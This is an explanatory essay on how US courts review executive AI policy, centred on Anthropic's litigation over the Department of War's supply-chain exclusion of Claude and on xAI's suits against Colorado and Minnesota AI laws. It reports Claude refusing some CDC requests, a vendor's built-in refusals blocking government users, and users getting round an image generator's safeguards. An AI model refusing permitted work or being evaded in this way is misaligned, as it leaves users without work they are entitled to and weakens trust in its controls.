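# Courts as a check on executive AI policy in the United States

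## How a challenge to federal AI policy moves through the courts

Federal courts can block or cancel executive actions that violate a statute or the Constitution. AI developers, states and civil society groups have asked courts to use this power against executive AI policy. Such policy consists of what the president and federal agencies do about AI through orders, rules, contracts, funding conditions or dismissals, without a new law from Congress. The government usually responds that these choices belong to elected officials and the experts who work for them, especially when national security is at stake, and judges often agree.

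Executive AI policy takes several forms:

- A procurement ban shuts a supplier out of government purchasing. In March 2026 the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, excluded the company Anthropic's AI model, Claude, from its supply chain. That ban is the subject of the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026); the D.C. Circuit is a federal court of appeals in Washington.
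- A presidential directive tells agencies what to do. In a social media post of February 27, 2026, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reproduces, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.
- A funding condition ties federal money to conduct that the administration wants. A December 2025 executive order directed the Commerce Department to deny certain broadband grants to states with AI laws it considers onerous.
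- An export rule limits what companies may sell abroad. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require licenses for sales of advanced AI chips to China.
- A dismissal changes who runs an office. In May 2025 President Trump moved to dismiss Shira Perlmutter, the head of the U.S. Copyright Office, a day after the office released a report on training AI with copyrighted works.

### The main claims

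Most challenges rest at least partly on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how federal agencies act and how courts review their actions. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) lists the conditions for bringing a case. A plaintiff must have standing, meaning a concrete injury that the court can remedy, and under the Act must challenge a final agency action rather than a negotiating position or a press release. The Supreme Court has held that the president is not an "agency" under the Act, so plaintiffs usually sue the departments that carry out a presidential order.

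The simplest claim is that an agency did something Congress never authorized. A judge compares the action with the terms of the statute the agency relies on. The law behind the procurement ban, for example, defines a supply chain risk as the risk that someone may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product to disrupt its use or spy through it. A court has to decide whether a supplier that limits what its product may do can fit that definition. The claim is harder to make against a president's own order. Lawyers call an act without any legal basis ultra vires, "beyond the powers", and courts review such acts only in limited situations. The Supreme Court held in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) that a plaintiff does not raise a constitutional claim simply by alleging that the president exceeded a statute.

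Arbitrary-and-capricious review concerns an agency's reasons more than its powers. Under the *State Farm* decision of 1983, an agency loses if it

- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider,
- ignored an important aspect of the problem,
- gave an explanation that runs counter to its own evidence, or
- reached a result too implausible to put down to expertise.

The challenger carries the burden of persuasion, and the judge normally looks only at the administrative record, the file of material behind the decision. An agency can therefore win with a policy that the judge thinks unwise. It can also win even if the official in charge wanted the result from the start, as the Supreme Court accepted in *Biden v. Texas* (2022). But it may not offer a contrived reason in place of the real one, which is why the administration lost *Department of Commerce v. New York* in 2019. An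 agency that loses on this ground can often write a better explanation and make the same decision again.

A First Amendment retaliation claim alleges that the government punished speech. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied a three-part test: the plaintiff engaged in protected activity, the government's response would deter "a person of ordinary firmness" from continuing, and the speech was a substantial motive for that response. If the plaintiff shows all three, the government must prove that it *would* have done the same thing without any wish to retaliate, not merely that it *could* have. When the government acts as an employer or a customer, courts weigh the speaker's interest against the agency's need to get its work done, which gives the government more latitude than it has when it regulates the public. As a customer, it may also turn away a supplier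 because it dislikes the terms. The outcome therefore depends in large part on whether officials reacted to what a company said or to what it refused to sign, and the two courts in the Anthropic litigation disagreed on that question.

Due process, under the Fifth Amendment, is a claim about procedure. The plaintiff first needs a protected interest. No company has a right to a government contract, but it does have a right to be considered for one in common with everyone else, and courts step in when an official label both damages its reputation and takes that right away. They then apply the balancing test of *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which weighs

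- the importance of the private interest,
- the risk of error under the procedure used and the value of further safeguards, and
- the government's interest, including the burden of doing more.

The government normally has to give notice and a chance to respond before it acts against someone. Real urgency can justify acting first, for instance when a suspected terrorist group would move its money if warned of a freeze. A challenger who wins on this ground may gain little. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit found fault with the procedure the Pentagon had used to label Hesai a "Chinese military company", but it sent the matter back without canceling the label.

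### From the district court to the Supreme Court

Unless Congress has provided otherwise, a suit begins before a single judge in one of the 94 federal district courts. Mead (2024), in *Choice of Forum for Judicial Review of Agency Rules*, a report to a federal body that studies agency procedure, describes how such suits proceed. Plaintiffs may sue in the district where they reside, among other places, which gives them some choice of court. The loser can appeal to the court of appeals for that region, or circuit, where a panel of three judges normally decides. The losing side on appeal can then ask for a hearing en banc, in which the full court of appeals takes up the case and can replace the panel's decision. A majority of the circuit's active judges must vote to grant the hearing, and most requests fail. Those that succeed can have a large effect. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed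 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, points to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favored the executive.

The Supreme Court is the last stage, and it chooses which cases to hear. It rejects the vast majority of petitions and gives full briefing and argument to roughly fifty to eighty cases a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The "Interim Docket" or "Shadow Docket"* (2026).

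Many statutes send challenges directly to a court of appeals, skipping the district court. The law behind the Anthropic procurement ban sends them to the D.C. Circuit, bars review anywhere else, and gives the supplier 60 days from notification to file, compared with the default limit of six years for suing the United States. The usual justification is that district courts specialize in finding facts, through witnesses and the exchange of documents, while review of an agency decision mostly relies on an existing record. Starting in the district court would therefore have two courts answer the same questions from the same record, a duplication that the Supreme Court gave as a reason for direct review in 1985. Mead thinks a first round in the district court adds more than earlier commentators allowed, because it develops the facts and narrows the issues, but still favors direct review for agency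 rules. Direct review saves a challenger time but removes a round of review, so the first ruling, by three appellate judges, is final unless the full court or the Supreme Court steps in.

Congress has followed no discernible plan in assigning disputes to courts. Mead and Fromherz's *Choosing a Court to Review the Executive* calls the result a "jurisdictional maze". One dispute can end up in two courts at once if the government invokes two statutes, as it did against Anthropic. Even the short route takes months. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records a petition on March 9, 2026, an expedited schedule, a panel ruling on September 25 and a request for en banc rehearing on October 13, with the case still open in November.

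### Orders that apply while the case continues

A supplier can lose its customers in far less time than that, so much of the litigation is over temporary orders. A preliminary injunction blocks an action while the lawsuit continues. A stay suspends a ruling or a government action while a higher court considers it. The Supreme Court distinguished the two in *Nken v. Holder* (2009), an immigration case: a court uses an injunction to direct a person's conduct, and a stay to temporarily suspend the order that person is relying on. A government that has lost in the district court can ask for a stay of the injunction, and a challenger who has gone directly to a court of appeals can ask for a stay of the agency's decision.

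The test for a preliminary injunction comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008). Environmental groups had won limits on the Navy's sonar training off southern California to protect whales and other marine mammals, and the Supreme Court lifted the limits that the Navy contested. The four factors in *Winter* largely match the four in *Nken*.

Courts first consider the likelihood of success on the merits. A plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction must be likely to win the case. An applicant for a stay must make a "strong showing" that it is likely to win, and a chance that is merely "better than negligible" is not enough.

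The next factor is irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later judgment could not undo. The lower courts in *Winter* had asked only whether such harm was possible, but the Supreme Court required it to be likely. Under *Nken*, too, a mere possibility is not enough. Lost money often doesn't qualify because a defendant can pay it back, but the Administrative Procedure Act does not allow money damages against federal agencies. In its April order in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit counted the company's financial losses as irreparable where it could not recover them.

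The other two factors are the balance of hardships between the parties and the public interest. Under *Nken*, they merge when the government is the opposing party, and courts consider them once the applicant has satisfied the first two, which the Court called the most critical. These factors can settle a case alone. The Navy won on them in *Winter* because the justices gave great weight to senior officers' judgment about training. The Court did not rule on whether the Navy had broken environmental law, and it added that military interests do not always prevail. In April 2026, the D.C. Circuit similarly refused Anthropic a stay on the balance of harms, left the merits for later and sped up the case. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting in *Winter*, preferred a sliding scale on which a very strong legal claim could make up for less certain harm.

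A dispute over a temporary order can reach the Supreme Court within weeks through its emergency docket, which handles requests for urgent interim orders. The justices generally decide these requests on short briefs without oral argument, and often without giving reasons. The Court's order lasts only until the courts rule on the merits, but the Congressional Research Service notes that it may be the last ruling that makes any practical difference.

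### Reliability as a chain

A challenger who counts on the courts needs five things to go right. Someone must be able to sue, a court must grant relief, the relief must survive appeal, it must come in time to matter, and the government must obey. The probability of the whole is the product of the five, provided that each is the probability of that step *given* that the earlier ones have succeeded. The figures here are invented:

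| Step | Chance, given the steps before | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can sue | 90% | 90% |
| A court grants relief | 70% | 63% |
| The relief survives appeal | 70% | 44% |
| It comes in time | 75% | 33% |
| The government obeys | 90% | 30% |

The challenger's chance of success at each step is well above 50 percent, yet it gets what it needs less than a third of the time. This figure would not prove that the courts had failed, since the government acted lawfully in some of the cases that challengers lose.

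The condition "given the steps before" is important because the 70 percent for surviving appeal covers only cases in which a court has already granted relief, and those are not typical lawsuits. A case that persuaded one judge is more likely than average to persuade three more. But an order that stops something the administration badly wants also gives it more reason to appeal, and perhaps to look for a way around the order. Multiplying average rates from unrelated studies would miss both effects. Timing also affects the other steps. An injunction in the third week may be all that a company needs, but a stay in the fifth week may take it away.

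Figures from past cases are skewed by a selection effect, because the disputes that people file, appeal or persuade a higher court to accept differ from disputes in general. Plaintiffs hold back weak claims and look for friendly districts. Agencies sometimes withdraw a policy before a judge can rule on it, and those withdrawals are never counted as defeats. The Congressional Research Service cites one commentator who attributes the government's many emergency wins at the Supreme Court in 2025 partly to its being "very selective" about which cases it brought there. For example, suppose that district courts block 100 policies, and the government takes only its 25 best cases to the Supreme Court and wins 20. Its win rate there is 80 percent, even though 80 of the 100 policies are still blocked.

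## Two courts, one company: Anthropic against the Department of War

Anthropic's case against the Department of War is the most fully litigated dispute over federal AI policy so far. Two courts have ruled on the merits, on largely the same facts, and they disagree. In August 2026 Rita Lin, a district judge in San Francisco, held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech. In September a D.C. Circuit panel, applying a different statute, upheld the Department's decision to exclude Claude from its supply chain.

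### From contract talks to a blacklist

Defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Department always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that these limits were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

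In fall 2025 the Department asked for a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. The Department replied that no supplier should be able to veto lawful military operations. On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and make it supply Claude without restrictions.

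Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Just over an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation, dated March 3, rested on two statutes. Section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code protects national security systems, and section 4713 of title 41 protects a wider range of federal information technology. Only the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges under section 4713, so Anthropic sued there and in California on the same day.

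| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after filing |
|---|---|---|
| February 27 | Trump and Hegseth post their directives | – |
| March 3 | Hegseth signs the formal designation | – |
| March 9 | Anthropic files both suits | 0 |
| March 26 | Lin issues a preliminary injunction | 17 |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit refuses a stay | 30 |
| May 19 | D.C. Circuit hears argument | 71 |
| August 27 | Lin grants Anthropic summary judgment on most claims | 171 |
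| September 25 | D.C. Circuit rules for the government, 2 to 1 | 200 |
| October 13 | Anthropic petitions for rehearing | 218 |

Summary judgment is a final ruling without a trial, which a judge can give when the parties do not genuinely dispute the important facts. The D.C. Circuit took 29 days longer to rule, although it had expedited the case and the case had not first gone through a district court. Extra rounds of briefing, recorded on the court's docket, account for much of the gap. Two days after the argument, the judges asked for more briefs. In June, Anthropic received the Department's decision on reconsidering the exclusion, and the court joined a second petition to the first and ordered another round of briefs, which lasted until August 3. Judge Karen Henderson would have refused that last round.

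### What counts as a supply chain risk

The two statutes define the term in similar but not identical words:

| | Section 3252 (California) | Section 4713 (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
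| To what end | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" |

The government based its case for both designations largely on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating the contract. He wrote that Anthropic was trying to give itself "an operational veto" by insisting on its restrictions, and that this met the legal definition.

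Lin disagreed. She read section 3252 as directed at covert acts and hacking, and found that a supplier's open position on contract terms involved neither. A Senate report from 2010, when Congress passed the law, describes the danger as counterfeit or malicious code. The Department's own instructions from 2012 refer to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". She reasoned that if a supplier became an adversary by asking questions or holding out for its terms, the statute would not limit the Secretary at all. The Department could also have ended its purchases of Claude in the ordinary way, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the transition.

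Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao in the D.C. Circuit, held that section 4713 does not require a bad motive or secrecy. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case. On that reading, a supplier that trains a model to refuse certain tasks can fit the definition, because what matters is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

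One practical argument for this reading is that a commander whose software won't perform a task has the same problem whether the supplier acted from malice or from conscience. The America First Policy Institute, a pro-administration think tank, argued in a D.C. Circuit brief that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even without any intent to sabotage (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). That may well be true, but the court also had to decide whether Congress wrote this statute to address that risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to other threats.

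Henderson made a similar objection in her dissent, which dealt only with the definition. Using the same rules of interpretation as the majority, along with the legislative history, she concluded that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". On the majority's reading, she wrote, any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Department finds unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes her making a similar point at the argument in May, when she said that she could see no "evidence of maliciousness". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the D.C. Circuit case describes her as arguing that Anthropic *did* fall within the definition, which contradicts the passages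 that CCIA quotes.

The wording of section 4713 helped the government, because "any person" plainly includes a friendly American company and "manipulate" is a weaker word than "subvert". But Henderson applied the same wording and reached a conclusion close to Lin's, so the difference between the statutes can't be the whole explanation.

### Deference and the danger of a "black box"

Both courts accepted that they owed the government deference on national security, but Lin still compared the Department's stated fears with its conduct. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security days before he called the company a threat. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. Lin thought none of this fit a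 genuine belief that the company might sabotage its own product, and that even the greatest deference could not make up for the lack of any articulable basis for that suspicion.

The majority in Washington held that judgments about national security call for "more deference", and the D.C. Circuit found "ample support" for the exclusion. Katsas gave three main reasons:

- Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude to prevent some tasks.
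- Those restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked on more than one occasion.
- A recent disagreement over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation had left the Department unsure that the model would perform.

Lin had considered what appear to be some of the same incidents and gave them little weight. In one, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In another, an Anthropic executive talking to a software vendor questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Before the designation, Amodei told the Department that the company had no objection to that use.

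The government's technical argument changed during the litigation. Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Department has deployed it, and the government offered nothing to rebut this. It argued instead that the company might hide changes in a future version before delivering it. Lin answered that the Department tests every new model and decides when to deploy it. She added that many software suppliers could hide changes in the same way, and that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

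The D.C. Circuit was more receptive to an argument about what happens before delivery. At the hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Unpredictability alone would count against every AI company. The government's reason for singling out Anthropic was that a buyer who can't fully inspect a product has to trust the seller, and Anthropic had said openly that it would not support some lawful uses. Lin thought this amounted to penalizing a company for its views, but the majority thought it was a risk the Secretary was entitled to weigh.

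### Retaliation for speech, or refusal of a contract term

Michael's memorandum contained support for both sides. He wrote that the risk increased when Anthropic insisted on terms that would constrain the Department beyond the law, and that Anthropic had used the talks for its own public relations, in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The government argued that it would have acted the same way without the speech. Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without consequences, it said, and the dispute began only when the company refused the contract term. It also pointed out that the Department kept negotiating after his public statements, which would make little sense if the statements had been the problem.

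Lin did not accept this. The two restrictions had been in place for two years before anyone in the Department raised a supply chain concern, and by then the dispute had reached the newspapers. The government had also told her that its worry about hidden changes existed "regardless of DoW's contractual rights", and she took this as a concession that signing would not have saved Anthropic. In her view, the talks continued on a second track because officials were willing to make a quiet deal after publicly punishing the company. The posts of February 27 supported her view. In them, the president had called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and Hegseth had accused it of "a master class in arrogance".

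The D.C. Circuit rejected the claim because the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a term the Department considered essential, not for supporting more regulation of AI. Lin focused on different speech, Anthropic's public criticism of the Department during the negotiations, which was much closer to the punishment in time and subject than its general views on regulation were.

They were also reviewing different measures. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only an exclusion from one department's supply chain, which resembles a customer's choice of supplier. Lin also reviewed a ban covering every federal agency and a boycott by every military contractor, neither of which an ordinary purchasing decision needs. For the same reason, she distinguished her case from a 2026 ruling in which the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above her, sided with the administration against a federal employees'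 union. The hostile remarks in that case appeared only in talking points issued alongside the order, and the appeals court concluded that the president would have issued the order anyway. The government could rely on that decision in an appeal.

### Notice

Anthropic had no chance to answer the accusations before the government acted on them. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit in its opening brief that it received notice on March 4 but did not get the determination until March 19, ten days after it sued. Lin held that this violated due process. The government had shown no urgency, and a short exchange could have cleared up its mistake about who controls a deployed model. Secrecy did not justify skipping that exchange either, since the government later filed its whole administrative record publicly.

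She also found that the Department had broken its own rules. Section 3252 requires the Secretary to determine that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available, and to tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth's letters to six congressional committees contained only a stock sentence to that effect. The regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it. He said his office had taken over such assessments for AI in a reorganization.

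Section 4713 gives the Department more discretion. It normally requires notice and an opportunity to respond before an exclusion, but an agency head may delay both if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. The D.C. Circuit held that the Department had notified Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair opportunity to contest the decision. Anthropic argues in its petition for rehearing that the Secretary skipped steps Congress required. Lin's due process ruling had relied heavily on the D.C. Circuit's own precedents, including the *Hesai* decision of August 18, so the two rulings are especially hard to reconcile on this point.

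### The claim Anthropic lost in California

Anthropic also argued that President Trump's directive was ultra vires because neither a statute nor the Constitution let him order every agency to stop using one company's products. Lin ruled for the government on this claim. Anthropic had cited four procurement statutes in passing without claiming that the president had violated any of them, which was not enough under *Dalton v. Specter*. It also had not shown that he clearly exceeded whatever background authority the Constitution gives him.

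The loss made little difference to Anthropic, since the same directive was blocked on First Amendment and due process grounds. It matters more for anyone challenging a presidential order that contains no insults and doesn't mention the target's speech, because they might have only the claim that failed here.

A separate claim rested on a rule that agencies may impose sanctions only as the law authorizes. Lin upheld the claim against the Department of War and eight other agencies, but not against five, including NASA and the Department of Commerce, that had taken only interim steps.

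### What each ruling changed

The March injunction restored the situation that existed before February 27. It forced the administration to remove the label, AP (2026) reported. It did not require the Department to use Claude or stop it from lawfully moving to another supplier. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit on April 2 but did not ask for an emergency stay, and Lin later noted that the government had complied for more than five months. Both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

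Lin could not block the section 4713 exclusion, and it remained in force after the D.C. Circuit refused a stay in April. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, explained that contractors still could not use Anthropic's models on defense contracts. In early March the Department's chief information officer had ordered its offices to remove the company's products within 180 days. That period ended at the beginning of September, about three weeks before the D.C. Circuit decided whether the exclusion was lawful.

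Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions would cut its revenue from defense contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent and cost it several billion dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with doubts, and one partner switched to a competing model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. But the company's revenue grew between April and June, while the injunction blocked the wider bans and the section 4713 exclusion remained in force. This suggests that the wider bans were the larger commercial threat, and lends some support to the D.C. Circuit's description of the harm in April as "relatively contained".

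In August Lin ruled that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction and to vacatur, which cancels an agency's action. She left the terms to a separate order and refused the government's request for a seven-day pause. The next day Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. *Anthropic touts district court win in appellate blacklisting fight* (Miller, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to use the ruling in its D.C. Circuit case, while the administration urged that court to disregard it. A district court's decision does not bind a court of appeals, and three weeks later the D.C. Circuit panel ruled against Anthropic.

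Taken together, the two merits rulings left the government's measures in this position:

| Measure | Position after both rulings |
|---|---|
| Presidential directive to every agency | Unlawful retaliation; Lin held that an injunction should stop agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors' business with Anthropic | Unlawful; the government conceded that no statute allowed it |
| Designation under section 3252 | Unlawful; Lin held that it should be vacated |
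| Exclusion under section 4713 | Upheld and in force |

Anthropic can therefore compete for civilian contracts, and military contractors can use Claude in work unrelated to the Department. Anthropic still cannot work for the Department itself. After the September ruling, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, written by lawyers for Law360, advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor that stops would be doing voluntarily much of what Hegseth had no power to order.

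On October 13, Anthropic petitioned the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the majority gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that the ruling conflicts with precedent and with Lin's decision. The court had not ruled on the petition when Morse assessed its chances on November 20.

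### What one case can show

This one dispute shows that a company can obtain an order against a presidential directive within 17 days, and that the government can obey that order for months without asking a higher court to suspend it. It also shows that an administration can lose badly under one statute and still keep its most important measure by invoking another.

The case is much weaker evidence of how often challengers win. Four judges have ruled on the merits, and they split evenly, with Lin and Henderson opposing Katsas and Rao. A partisan explanation fits their appointments only partly. President Biden appointed Lin and President Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, as Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* notes, but George H. W. Bush, also a Republican, appointed Henderson. We also can't isolate why the courts disagreed, because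 the statute, the measures under review and the judges all differed between the two cases.

Anthropic was also an unusual plaintiff. It could afford two lawsuits, and in the D.C. Circuit fifteen outside briefs supported it, while one supported the government. Officials had announced the punishment and their reasons on social media before they did the paperwork. Lin relied on those posts at almost every step of her retaliation ruling, so officials who wanted to avoid a similar ruling in the future could put less of their reasoning in writing.

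## The other lawsuits over federal AI policy

No other dispute over federal AI policy has produced as many rulings as Anthropic's. The best documented of the other disputes are two suits that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought against state AI laws. The Justice Department argued against the state law in both. These suits test state power more than presidential power, but they show how the administration uses the courts to carry out its AI policy. Other plaintiffs have sued the executive branch over a dismissal, cancelled grants and the monitoring of non-citizens. In each case, AI was part of the government's action or its alleged motive.

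### The executive order on state AI laws

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an order against state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. An executive order cannot void a state law. Only the Constitution, treaties, acts of Congress and regulations that Congress has authorized can do that. The order therefore gives tasks to federal agencies, and most of them were late. WLF (2026), the free-market Washington Legal Foundation, took stock on June 22:

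| Agency | Task | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Set up a task force to challenge state AI laws | Done on January 9 |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | Overdue since March 11 |
| Commerce Department | Declare states with such laws ineligible for certain broadband funds | Overdue since March 11 |
| Federal Trade Commission | Explain when its power over deceptive practices overrides state AI laws | Overdue since March 11 |
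| Federal Communications Commission | Consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws | Waiting for the Commerce Department's list |

No court appears to have ruled on whether the order itself is lawful. *Showdown* (2025), by the law firm Cooley, said the day after the signing that states and others might challenge it. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found no indication that the White House had withheld money from any state. Until it does, a state will struggle to show the concrete injury that a lawsuit requires. A state that lost a broadband grant would have a much better case, because it could argue that Congress never made the money depend on a state's AI laws.

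Lawyers also disagree about the constitutional theory behind the order. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have long inferred from this that states may not discriminate against commerce from other states or burden it too heavily. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, suggested that the federal government could override state AI laws on this basis. The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2026) quotes John Bergmayer of the nonprofit Public Knowledge replying that states regulate interstate commerce "all the time". He cited *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court let California restrict the sale of pork even though most of the affected farmers were in other states. An AI model sold nationwide is in a similar position. But the decision kept the rule against discrimination, so a state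 law that favored local AI companies could still be struck down.

The threat doesn't seem to have deterred state legislatures. ABC News quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, as saying that lawmakers introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. Many of the new bills were narrower, but governors had blocked several of the broad earlier bills before the order.

The attorney general created the AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws that conflict with the president's policy (Department of Justice, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*, 2026). It may argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is "otherwise unlawful". The Task Force consults White House advisers about which laws to challenge. A second Justice Department group, reported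 in November, coordinates the department's own criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, 2026).

### Colorado: a pause and then a repeal

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the first broad state law on "high-risk" AI systems, those that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or a place in education. It required developers and users of such systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and was due to take effect on June 30, 2026. xAI sued on April 9. According to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, the company claimed that the law

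- compelled speech and discriminated by viewpoint, in violation of the First Amendment,
- regulated businesses outside Colorado and burdened interstate commerce,
- was too vague in key provisions, and
- violated the Equal Protection Clause.

The Justice Department joined the suit on April 24. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) describes this as the first federal move to invalidate a state AI law under the December order. The department argued only that the law violates equal protection. It objected to disparate-impact liability, which can apply when a system's results harm one group more than others, even if nobody intended that. The department argued that developers would have to discriminate to avoid liability, by adjusting results by race or sex. It also objected to an exemption for systems whose sole purpose is to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

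One weakness of the argument about disparate impact is that federal employment law has recognized the same kind of liability since 1971. But the argument is still a serious one. Justice Antonin Scalia warned in 2009 that disparate-impact rules and equal protection would eventually conflict, and the Supreme Court has become more skeptical of racial classifications since then.

No judge has had to resolve the question in this case. On the day the department intervened, xAI and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed to suspend the deadlines and pause enforcement. A magistrate judge approved the pause on April 27, 18 days after xAI sued. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), the pause protected companies from penalties for anything they did up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction.

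The judge approved an agreement without deciding whether the law was constitutional, so WLF was generous in counting this as the Task Force's first win in court. Cooper and colleagues add that the department did not mention the Task Force in its press statement, or the law's effects on other states in its complaint, even though the executive order puts that theory first.

The legislature then removed most of what the parties were fighting about. On May 14 Colorado repealed the act and replaced it with a narrower one that applies from January 1, 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The new act will require companies to tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them, and will let those people ask for human review. EPIC, a privacy group that supports state regulation, says in *Colorado Legislature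 Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the change may make some or all of xAI's claims moot, leaving a court nothing to decide on them.

The lawsuit probably added to the pressure for repeal, but it is hard to say how much. Governor Jared Polis and Weiser had both criticized the act long before xAI sued, and the legislature had already postponed it. The administration kept using the act as an example after the repeal. In July, Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* on a federal proposal that specifically mentioned it.

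The suit may last well into 2027. Under the April agreement, xAI would seek its injunction after Weiser finished writing rules. His office was still at the draft stage on October 26, when it held a hearing, more than six months after xAI sued. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that businesses would get the final rules only shortly before they took effect. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months to comply. Weiser's office had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", a promise that would not bind it later.

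### Minnesota: refused in September, granted in October

Minnesota's law is much more specific. It prohibits websites, apps and software from letting users create realistic images that show an intimate body part of an identifiable person when the original photo did not. Violations carry penalties of up to $500,000. The state said it was responding to a "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material made by products like xAI's Grok Imagine.

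xAI argues that the law restricts far more speech than the First Amendment allows. It also objects that the law imposes strict liability, so a company could be liable for an image even if it had prohibited such images, built safeguards against them and been deceived by a user. xAI says it does prohibit them and has sued users who get around its safeguards. The usual reply to objections of this kind is that the company controls the tool and is in the best position to prevent the harm.

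| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after filing |
|---|---|---|
| July 27 | xAI sues | 0 |
| July 31 | Judge Donovan Frank refuses a temporary restraining order | 4 |
| August 1 | The law takes effect | 5 |
| August 18 | Justice Department files a statement | 22 |
| September 4 | Frank refuses a preliminary injunction, and xAI appeals | 39 |
| October 2 | The Eighth Circuit blocks the law during the appeal | 67 |

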